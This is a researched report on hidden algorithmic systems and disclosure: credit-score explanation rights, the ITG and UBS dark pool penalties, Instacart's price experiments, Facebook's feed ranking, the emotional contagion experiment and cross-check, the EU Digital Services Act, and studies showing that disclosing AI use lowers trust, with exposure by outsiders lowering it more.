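Complex models make the reasons for refusing credit harder to state. A traditional scorecard adds up points, so the lender can list the items that lowered the applicant's score the most. Suppose a complex model rejects a woman because she has both a new job and a high card balance, but would have accepted her with only one of those problems. Neither factor mattered more than the other, and different methods of explaining the model may rank them differently. A model with hundreds of inputs can contain many such combinations.

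The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, said in 2022 that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest item on a standard form if the real reason was something else, such as where a person shopped. The agency has since become friendlier to lenders, withdrawing 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and proposing that November to stop enforcing the lending discrimination law against policies that harm a group without intent to discriminate. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from a statute, so the CFPB can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance.

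Lenders are therefore still legally required to give the notice when they use complex models. The reasons in it may be inaccurate, and an applicant can't check them against the model, although an examiner can if the lender has kept the model and the inputs.

### Europe: a score can be a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The ruling largely rejected European credit agencies' frequent argument that they only calculate scores and the lender makes the decision. The case involved a German woman who, after a lender turned her down, asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

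The ruling closed a gap that had let both the lender and the agency avoid explaining the score. The lender didn't know how the agency had calculated it, and the agency claimed that it hadn't decided anything. The ruling also bears on the French family benefits fund's argument that its risk score isn't a decision. But the fund's inspectors left more than a third of the highest-scoring households unchecked, so a court could still find that they didn't draw on the score strongly enough for it to count as a decision.

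A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. One acceptable explanation might be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

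If the agency says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer can also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people would be able to check themselves. This suggests that scoring can work even when customers understand it.

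The European right is weaker than the American one in one respect. Refused American applicants receive the notice without asking, but Europeans usually have to request the explanation, so they must first realise that a score played a part. The agency then has a month to answer, or longer in complicated cases. The Austrian customer had to go to court over a €10 contract, which most people would not do.

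### Share trading: the regulator found what clients couldn't

Large investors sometimes trade shares in a dark pool, a private venue that doesn't display their orders. If other traders could see that a pension fund wanted to buy a million shares, they might push up the price before the fund finished buying. Clients therefore rely on the operator to keep their orders confidential.

The American broker ITG ran a dark pool called POSIT and advertised that it traded only for its clients. From April 2010 to July 2011 it also ran a secret trading desk, Project Omega. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2015), the desk watched a live feed of orders that other brokers had sent to ITG's trading algorithms. If a client wanted to buy a share that was available at $10.02 while other buyers were offering $10.00, Omega would buy one on the open market for $10.00, sell it to the client in POSIT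 for $10.02 and keep the difference. Its staff also made sure that those clients' orders were set to accept the worse price.

ITG's compliance department had banned the firm's Omega trading desk from seeing client orders. Senior managers learned in December 2010 that it was seeing them anyway, suspended the desk and reprimanded the executive in charge. Within weeks they let it restart without the live feeds of client orders, though it could still identify which clients it was trading with. ITG told neither its clients nor the SEC. The firm considered Omega an "experiment" and planned to announce it if it grew, so clients would have learned about the desk only after ITG had tested it on them.

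ITG's clients learned about Omega in the summer of 2015, five years after it began. ITG admitted breaking the law and paid the US Treasury an $18 million penalty, the $2.08 million that Omega had taken in, and interest. In 2019, a judge approved the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit listed by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The settlement compensated people who had invested in ITG, not the clients whose orders Omega had used.

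Compensating the clients might have been feasible, because the SEC found that Omega's staff had analysed their profits and losses client by client. But the sums would have been small. Omega traded about 262 million shares with clients in POSIT, so even if all its revenue came from those trades, it made less than a cent per share. No client would notice a loss that small on a single trade, let alone trace it to a secret desk.

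ITG and its managers suffered more than most of the public operators described earlier. According to Finextra's *Ousted ITG CEO seeks $13m*, its chief executive lost his job over claims that he hadn't given the board the details, and then sought $13 million from the firm. Patterson (2015), in *ITG Sees Its August 2015 Trading Volumes Fall Substantially*, reports that the number of shares ITG traded in the US fell by 34.9% in the month of the settlement. This is some evidence that exposure damaged its legitimacy, although one month's trading also depends on the market. Unlike a Swedish parent dealing with the social insurance agency, a broker's clients can take their business elsewhere.

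#### UBS told some clients and not others

The bank UBS hid features of its dark pool from some users. One was PrimaryPegPlus, an order type available from June 2010. American rules generally require share prices in whole cents, so that nobody can jump the queue by offering a trivial amount more. With PrimaryPegPlus, a trader could bid $50.002 and get ahead of everyone who had bid $50.00. UBS promoted it almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell very quickly. In its order against UBS, the SEC (2015) found that about eight of the roughly 35 existing subscribers never heard about it from the bank.

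The other feature worked against some of the same fast traders. From March 2010, UBS let clients who paid to use its trading algorithms avoid trading with subscribers that it had labelled "non-natural". It did not tell all subscribers until July 2012. When one employee suggested telling a firm about its label, a colleague replied that doing so "raises too many questions".

SEC examiners found PrimaryPegPlus and warned that it might be illegal. UBS withdrew it in March 2011, nine months after launch. The SEC's order doesn't describe any client complaint that led the examiners to it. The public didn't learn of it until January 2015, when UBS agreed to pay about $14.4 million without admitting or denying the findings. That money also went to the Treasury.

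UBS had also failed to keep some legally required order records, including records of which orders had used the shield against fast traders. Even an investigator with full legal powers would find it difficult to work out which subscribers the shield had affected in the months when those records were missing.

At the time, dark pools had to describe their operations to the SEC on a form that was normally confidential. ITG left Omega off its form, but only the regulator would have learned of it if ITG had included it. In 2018 the SEC required dark pools for listed shares to file a more detailed form, much of which the public can read. Sidley's *SEC Adopts New Disclosure Regime for NMS Stock ATSs* (2018), a law firm's summary, notes that the SEC had brought 12 disciplinary actions against such venues, virtually all involving unequal treatment of subscribers or misuse of their confidential information.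 This is the clearest case so far in which a general disclosure rule followed exposures, though the rule came about three and a half years after the UBS settlement and nearly three years after ITG's.

### Instacart: volunteers compared their screens

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software firm Eversight in 2022 and began offering price experiments to shops. It assured them on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Someone could have found that page, but a shopper looking at a box of eggs had no way of knowing that another customer was seeing a different price.

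Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), a joint study with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, solved this by having people shop at the same time. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their Instacart baskets and took screenshots without buying anything. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 supplied files complete enough to use. The researchers found that:

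- 74% of the items had more than one price;
- for those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%;
- the total for an identical basket varied by about 7%.

At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Some shoppers also saw different "original" prices next to the same sale price. At a Seattle Safeway, everyone could buy a box of crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out price beside it was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the discount looked bigger to some people than to others.

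The study's most quoted figure, that price differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, is less convincing. It is 7% of a large annual grocery bill, so it compares a family that always gets a high-priced basket with one that always gets a low-priced basket. If Instacart assigned prices at random and changed the groups often, most families would pay something in between.

The researchers also found no meaningful link between Instacart's prices and a shopper's age, race, gender or income. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) had warned that automated pricing could make some groups consistently pay more. The finding fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers at random and used no personal data in these tests, though 193 self-selected volunteers are too few to rule out small differences. *Same Cart, Different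 Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), which presents the findings, points out that the company's patents describe using age, income and purchase history. Instacart replied that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. It also acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform might use data on people's behaviour to choose discounts.

The presentation is too harsh on another of Instacart's claims, that most customers saw the standard price. Its rebuttal is that 92% paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from a single shop, and both statements could be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest.

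The study came out on 9 December 2025, and 13 days later Instacart ended the tests that showed shoppers different prices for the same item. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC in the two weeks after publication. Shops and brands can still test different promotions and discounts, so two people may still pay different amounts for the same item. That month Instacart also agreed to refund customers $60 million in an unrelated case about delivery fees and subscriptions.

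#### New York's notice would have missed the tests

New York had already passed a law on personalised prices, which took effect on 10 November 2025. If a company uses a customer's personal data to set a price with an algorithm, it generally has to display this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

The law covers personalised pricing, which people fear most, but it may not cover the hidden tests that the volunteers found at Instacart. If those tests were as random as Instacart says, they used no personal data, so the law wouldn't have required a notice for them, even though they could make a shopper pay more.

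Even where the notice applies, it tells people much less than an adverse action notice does. Groundwork Collaborative notes that it doesn't reveal which data the company used or whether that data raised the price, and that it's unclear what shoppers could do about it. They could look for the item elsewhere, but they have no file to check or decision to appeal. The notice may be more useful to researchers and regulators, who can use it to identify companies to examine.

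In January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded details of Instacart's pricing, saying the company had put its disclosure on a page customers could reach only through fine print. Instacart said it was fully complying with the law, Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters. By March the attorney general was backing a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Attorney General Endorses Ban on Prices Set by Algorithm* (2026).

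### What inspectors and records add

| | What changed | Who got money | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit scores | Borrowers could see their scores; lenders kept using them | No general compensation for past errors | Federal law, 2003 |
| European credit scores | Refused customers gained a clearer right to an explanation | The rulings concerned information, not compensation | Court rulings, 2023 and 2025 |
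| Dark pools | ITG closed its desk and UBS withdrew its order type, both before the public knew | US Treasury; ITG's shareholders | Public filings, 2018 |
| Instacart | The company ended item price tests within two weeks | No refund announced for the tests | New York's law came before the exposure |

Instacart responded fastest to exposure, probably because it could easily drop the tests and its customers could shop elsewhere. The practice of credit scoring changed least because lenders had come to depend on it. Neither result required proof that the algorithm was inaccurate.

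The dark pools differ because a regulator could inspect them without waiting for a victim to complain. UBS's subscribers couldn't have seen a rival's order jump the queue by a fifth of a cent, but an examiner who read about the order type could recognise the problem. Sweden's inspectors also found a problem in a hidden system, but the agency rejected their conclusion and kept using the system for seven years. The SEC could threaten UBS with a penalty, which may be why the bank gave up PrimaryPegPlus after the examiners raised concerns.

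Legal powers can also replace much volunteer effort. It took hundreds of shoppers to reconstruct a small part of Instacart's pricing from the outside. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the companies have 45 days to respond and that the FTC can ask a court to force them. The agency can issue such orders without suspecting a particular company of breaking the law. However, these powers depend on officials wanting to use them. The FTC had begun a similar study in 2024, but Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration shelved it.

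Inspection also relies on operators to keep proper records and file honest reports, which UBS and ITG did not always do. And if a regulator corrects a system quietly, the people it has already harmed may remain uninformed. UBS withdrew its illegal order type in 2011, but the SEC did not tell the remaining subscribers what they had missed until it issued a public order nearly four years later.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that disclosure can be partial, because customers, competitors and the public need different information. A dark pool could give its regulator the full order records, tell every subscriber which order types exist, and still keep each client's trades private. If the regulator finds that the operator cheated particular clients, it can use the same records to identify them and work out what they are owed. The SEC can send penalties to harmed investors,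 but in the ITG and UBS cases it sent the money to the Treasury.

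## What happened when people learned that algorithms ranked what they read?

Volunteers exposed Instacart's price tests by looking up the same eggs at the same time. That check doesn't work on a social media feed, because two people will see different posts even if the company is doing nothing objectionable.

A ranking algorithm chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. It starts with a pool of candidates, such as everything her friends have posted lately. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to like, comment on or share it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company chose, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

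Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 15. A holiday photo with a 60% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. A political rant with a 20% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80, so it ranks above the photo. If the company cuts the weight on comments to 10, the photo scores 0.70 and the rant 0.60, so the photo ranks higher.

Facebook did not disclose the weights its ranking algorithm used. From 2017 it counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The public learned this in October 2021, when The Washington Post described leaked documents. By then Facebook had cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

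Readers can't detect ranking choices from the feed itself, whereas a benefit claimant notices when a payment stops. If a woman's brother posts something that ranks 900th and she stops reading after 100 posts, she sees the same posts as she would if he had posted nothing.

### Facebook users who thought they saw everything

Facebook's help pages explained how the News Feed, the stream of posts on its home page, decided which stories to show. Many users still did not know that Facebook ranked posts, as Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, found when they interviewed 40 of them in and around Champaign, Illinois. The sample roughly matched the US population in gender, age, race and income.

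The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something publicly, then asked whether the post would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 believed the feed contained everything their friends posted. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

People who had used Facebook longer or had more friends there were no more likely to know about the filter, but more active users were. All seven people who managed a page or group knew, and they pointed to Facebook's figures on how many people each post had reached. Those figures gave people information they could use, unlike the help pages, which were transparent in name only. Only three of the 15 who knew had heard about the filter from other people or the news.

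The researchers then used their software, FeedVis, to show everyone two columns side by side, one with every post from the person's friends over a week or less, and one with the posts that Facebook had selected. Fifteen of the 25 who hadn't known were very surprised by how much longer the first column was. Across the whole group, 19 people were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, and nine thought it wasn't Facebook's place to choose for them.

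Eleven people realised that they had misjudged their friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in their feeds didn't post. Others had concluded that a friend had left Facebook or didn't feel close enough to share things with them. McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, fails here because people who blame a friend for a slight have no reason to complain about an algorithm.

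Opinions softened within the session, which lasted one to three hours. By the end, 21 of the 40 participants appreciated the filter, often because many of the hidden posts were ones such as birthday messages between other people. When participants re-sorted a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with Facebook's choice of people, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

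Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. At least 21 had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting posts by date or by "liking" a friend's posts to keep seeing them. One wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to," and had stopped using Facebook.

This is direct evidence of how people react when they find out late, and it suggests that their initial anger may not predict what they think months later. Ten of the original 40 people didn't answer, but even if all ten had become less satisfied, 24 would still have been at least as satisfied as before.

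But the study can't show how much of the early anger came from learning late, because it had no comparison group who had known about the filter from the start. Participants also learned about the filter more gently than they would have from a newspaper story, because researchers walked them through their own feeds and showed them settings they could change. People can like a feed without accepting that Facebook has a right to filter it. In the follow-up, researchers asked about satisfaction and habits, so the answers don't show whether the nine people who had objected to Facebook's choosing for them changed their minds.

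A study of forty people in one part of Illinois also can't establish how many users overall were unaware. But larger surveys suggest that confusion was common and lasted. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they didn't understand well why some posts appeared in their feeds and others didn't.

### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether their friends' emotions affected their own. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study.

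Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Some people saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Each time a person loaded her feed, the software left out each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on her user ID. She could still find the omitted posts on her friends' own pages. For two control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random.

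When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Cutting negative posts had a similarly small opposite effect. Participants who posted wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.1 points is about one positive word fewer for every five people. Word counts are also only a rough guide to mood. Kramer and his colleagues had already argued that on a network of Facebook's size, even the smallest effect would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

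Many people said they might leave Facebook, but few seem to have done so. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that in a self-selected poll of Guardian readers, 84% of respondents said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were thinking of closing their accounts. Facebook's monthly users rose from 1.32 billion in the middle of 2014 to 1.39 billion at the end of the year.

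Facebook and Kramer apologised. The participants still had no way to find out whether Facebook had altered their feeds, although many people asked.

Facebook's own employee, Kramer, revealed this experiment, so it was a very late announcement rather than a leak, but it caused as much anger as many exposures by outsiders did. This counts somewhat against the mobilisation explanation, which assumes that people react more strongly when an outsider reveals a system. However, Kramer published to report a scientific finding, and most people learned about the experiment from journalists who presented it as a scandal.

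#### Were people angry about the secrecy?

Critics of Facebook's experiment objected to several things, only some of which involved secrecy. Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. Some commenters were upset that Facebook ran secret tests, whatever the subject. Others feared that the company could control people's moods or swing elections. Another group seems to have learned from the coverage that an algorithm ordered their feeds, and objected to that. Many commenters were unsurprised, and either mocked Facebook's users or saw nothing wrong. The researchers did not report how many comments fell into each group, so their work shows that people objected to secrecy but not how much secrecy mattered.

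During the controversy, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, surveyed online workers about different versions of Facebook's experiment. Among people who hadn't heard of it, 24% said that researchers should not be allowed to run the version Facebook actually ran. Opposition fell to 14% when the researchers only added positive posts, without hiding any. So people cared about what Facebook did to the feed as well as whether it asked first.

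The survey couldn't measure the effect of secrecy because none of the versions mentioned that Facebook had not asked for consent. One comparison suggests that secrecy may have increased opposition. Among people who had already heard about the real experiment, 46% opposed it, nearly twice the share among those who hadn't. Those who had heard about it may have known about the missing consent, but they had probably read hostile coverage too, and critics of Facebook may have been more likely to follow the story. People who had heard about it were also somewhat harsher about an unrelated experiment in which researchers tried to trick students into giving up their passwords.

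Some people may simply dislike experiments. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies in which people often rated a randomised test of two policies as less appropriate than giving everyone either policy without a test. Facebook changes its ranking for everyone without asking, and most people don't notice, so part of the anger in 2014 may have come from the word "experiment".

danah boyd, a researcher of technology and society, argued in *Untangling research and practice* that the debate over consent forms missed the point. In her view, people were angry because they were increasingly uneasy about what companies did with "big data". If she is right, an announcement in 2012 would have brought the same argument forward without preventing it. Experiments that vary only how people learn about a system, covered next, are better suited to isolating the cost of secrecy.

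#### Nobody had the power to punish it

American rules on research with human subjects generally require informed consent, but they didn't apply to Facebook, a private company. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The paper claimed that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Forbes soon reported that the policy in force that January didn't mention "research", and that Facebook added the word four months later.

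In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and Britain's data regulator questioned Facebook, but neither regulator penalised the company over the experiment. In October 2014 Facebook set up an internal review process for sensitive research. In 2019 two US senators proposed a bill requiring large platforms to get consent before running psychological experiments on users, but it did not become law.

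An earlier announcement would have let people refuse to take part, or at least complain while the test was running. It may not have led to a penalty, because the law had the same gap in 2012 as in 2014.

### Cross-check: the watchdog got a misleading answer

Facebook also hid how it treated prominent users. It normally removed posts that its software or reviewers judged to break its rules, but under a programme called cross-check, it left up such posts from certain accounts until someone had reviewed them again. Facebook mentioned the programme publicly in 2018, describing it as a second look to avoid mistakes. People could learn that cross-check existed, but not how many accounts it covered or how long the flagged posts stayed up.

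Facebook had created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content. While considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in early 2021, the Board asked whether his account had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook told the Board about cross-check only after this question. In May the Board recommended that Facebook explain the programme and publish its error rates. Facebook replied in June that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions" and that comparing its error rates with those of the ordinary process wasn't feasible.

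In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. They showed that the programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. Facebook's own reviewers called the practice "not publicly defensible" in 2019. That year the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and about 56 million people saw them before Facebook took them down.

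The following month the Board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook admitted that its phrase about a small number of decisions could mislead, agreed to share documents about the programme, and asked the Board for a formal opinion. The Board published that opinion in December 2022, after the company had renamed itself Meta.

The Board found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more than the company had suggested. When a first review found that a listed account's post broke the rules, Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision, and the post usually stayed up in the meantime. Meta had no data showing that the extra reviews made its decisions more accurate. It also refused to tell the Board who was on the list. In March 2023 Meta accepted 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part, but it would not publicly mark the protected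 accounts.

This is one of the better examples of exposure strengthening oversight. The Board already existed and had asked the right question, but it accepted a misleading answer until it could compare that answer with the company's documents. It also couldn't punish Facebook for misleading it. Like the New Orleans city council with its police reports, the Board had a right to information but depended on the operator to be honest.

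### Europe's duties to explain ranking and share data

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, direct power over services that at least 10% of the EU population use each month. The Commission can fine these services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services under its direct power.

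| What people couldn't see | What the Act requires | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Why some posts rank higher | Platforms state their main ranking criteria in plain language | How the criteria affected one person's feed |
| What a different ranking would show | The largest platforms offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | Posts that neither feed shows |
| That the platform demoted a user's post for breaking its rules | The platform tells the user and gives reasons | Low ranking for any other reason |
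| Harm across many users | The largest platforms publish risk assessments and outside audits, and give researchers data | Whatever nobody assessed or recorded |

The feed without profiling comes closest to what FeedVis did, because a reader can switch between the two feeds and notice differences. But platforms can make switching inconvenient. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The European Data Protection Board has since addressed the same problem in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It advises platforms to present both options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and stop collecting data to profile them while the other feed is on. It also accepts that showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision" about that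 person if the consequences are serious, as a credit score can.

The published risk assessments and audits are harder to use. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to help people search them.

#### What researchers can get

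The Act gives researchers two routes to data, one of which covers public information, such as posts that anyone can read. Some companies used to provide this data voluntarily, but Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). This part of the law partly restores that access.

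The other route covers internal data, and researchers have been able to use it since 29 October 2025. They apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there. They have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need it to study a serious risk to people in the EU. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

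The Commission's detailed rules give examples of data researchers can request, including records of which posts individual users saw and the results of tests that gave different users different versions of a feature. Researchers could use such data to answer questions that the subjects of Facebook's 2012 experiment could not.

Much depends in practice on what counts as data, which the Act never defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymised datasets that they define themselves. A total for a million users can't show which posts a depressed teenager saw on a particular evening. In September 2026 the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference that the access rules were helpful but imperfect, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

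#### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

TikTok has faced more accusations but no fine. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings about how TikTok handles researchers' access to public data (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*). On 6 November 2026 the Commission turned to the ranking itself, saying that TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a person watches, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s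 ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

It was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that none has yet had far-reaching consequences. The one on advertising did end with TikTok making binding commitments.

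#### Would the Act have helped earlier users?

If a company repeated Facebook's emotional contagion experiment in the EU today, a researcher could ask for the results and the Commission could demand an explanation, but the people in the experiment might never hear about it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their ranking in general terms. It does not clearly require them to tell users when they are placed in a test group. Those users would depend on a researcher or regulator knowing what to ask for, and on the company having kept the records.

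The Act would probably have made more difference to cross-check. A platform that gives the Commission misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, while Facebook suffered little more than embarrassment for its answer to its Oversight Board.

Even with these powers, oversight of ranking is slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024, when it was already common knowledge that an algorithm filled the feed, and took 33 months to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes. Martin reports that TikTok had already identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The delay in this case came from establishing how the algorithm affected people and whether the company's safeguards were adequate, so announcing earlier that the algorithm existed would have done little to shorten it.

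## Does being found out cost more trust than announcing AI use?

The study of Facebook's News Feed couldn't separate users' anger at the filter from their anger at learning about it late. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by describing the same use of AI to everyone, randomly varying who reveals it or when, and asking people how much they trust whoever used it.

An operator that doesn't disclose an AI system risks being found out. Taking that risk is foolish if announcing the system wouldn't reduce trust in the operator. If announcing it would reduce trust somewhat and being found out would reduce trust more, hiding the system can make sense for the operator when discovery is unlikely enough.

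### Admitting to AI use costs trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this question. Participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, among others, on tasks from writing messages to analysing data. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't.

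*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an account from the researchers' university, describes research with more than 5,000 participants. In that research, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

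Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that the AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, but trust still fell. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Using AI themselves didn't make people more forgiving, according to Glessmer (2025), whose teaching blog quotes the paper at length.

Doubts about the quality of AI's work can't fully explain this. In the grading experiment, students who heard that a human teaching assistant had done the marking trusted the professor more than those who heard that AI was used. That comparison alone could reflect a belief that AI marks badly. But Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trusted a person who used AI less than an AI that did the same task alone. If people were worried only about errors, adding a person should have raised their trust.

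Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate. By legitimacy they mean the perception that conduct is proper for its setting, which is narrower than accepting that a public body has the right to decide. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), broke this perception into three parts and tested them in written interviews and a further experiment:

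- **Typicality:** whether this is how people normally do the job.
- **Commitment:** whether the person is putting in effort and taking responsibility.
- **Authenticity:** whether the result reflects the person's own judgement.

For example, if a human resources manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, her colleagues may think she has broken with normal hiring practice, avoided work, and handed over a judgement they expected her to make. In the experiment, disclosure worsened all three perceptions in turn, and trust fell.

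Some of this may not apply well to a benefits office. Claimants don't expect a letter to express a caseworker's personality, so authenticity may matter less. Typicality could also matter less once most offices use AI, although the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the trust penalty will shrink over time. Commitment probably still matters, because a person accused of fraud would expect an official to have looked at her file.

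### Exposure costs more

In the last five of the 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann examined different ways people could learn of AI use. Disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew AI was involved. But exposure by a third party reduced trust more. Schilke told Ober that this was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Ober does not report how much more trust was lost.

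Psychologists had found a similar pattern decades earlier in mock trials. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out damaging evidence about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor brought it up. In the third, the defence lawyer mentioned it first and the prosecutor then repeated it, a tactic called stealing thunder. The evidence did less damage when the defence raised it first, and a second experiment with 148 students and a civil trial gave the same result. Williams and colleagues concluded that the tactic worked because it made the side that used it more credible.

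A follow-up, *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that mock jurors also reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging, even when the lawyer didn't play it down. But the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them. So an operator may gain little by announcing a system the day before a newspaper reveals it if the newspaper points out the timing.

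*Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) applied the idea to companies. In its first experiment, 65 Dutch students read a news story about a cholesterol drug that caused headaches. In one version the manufacturer had revealed the problem, and in the other an outside agency had. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the same manufacturer. When the manufacturer had revealed the problem, 59% ordered it, compared with 13% when the agency had. That is a very large difference for such a small change in the story, and with about 30 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller.

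Their second experiment also varied the company's past. Seventy-one students read that a chemicals company had spilled waste into the Rhine, and that either the company or an environmental group had announced it. The students then rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5:

| | Company revealed the spill | Environmental group revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a poor reputation | 2.83 | 2.31 |
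| Company with a good reputation | 2.77 | 2.78 |

The gap for the company with a poor reputation was about one standard deviation, which is large. For the company with a good reputation, who revealed the spill made no difference. A third experiment, about an insurer that had rejected valid claims, produced the same pattern.

Fennis and Stroebe offer two explanations. People expect an organisation to protect itself, so they find it more honest when it volunteers bad news. And when an outsider reveals the news, people may suspect that the organisation was hiding it and conclude that it must be serious. People are less likely to suspect this of a company with a good record.

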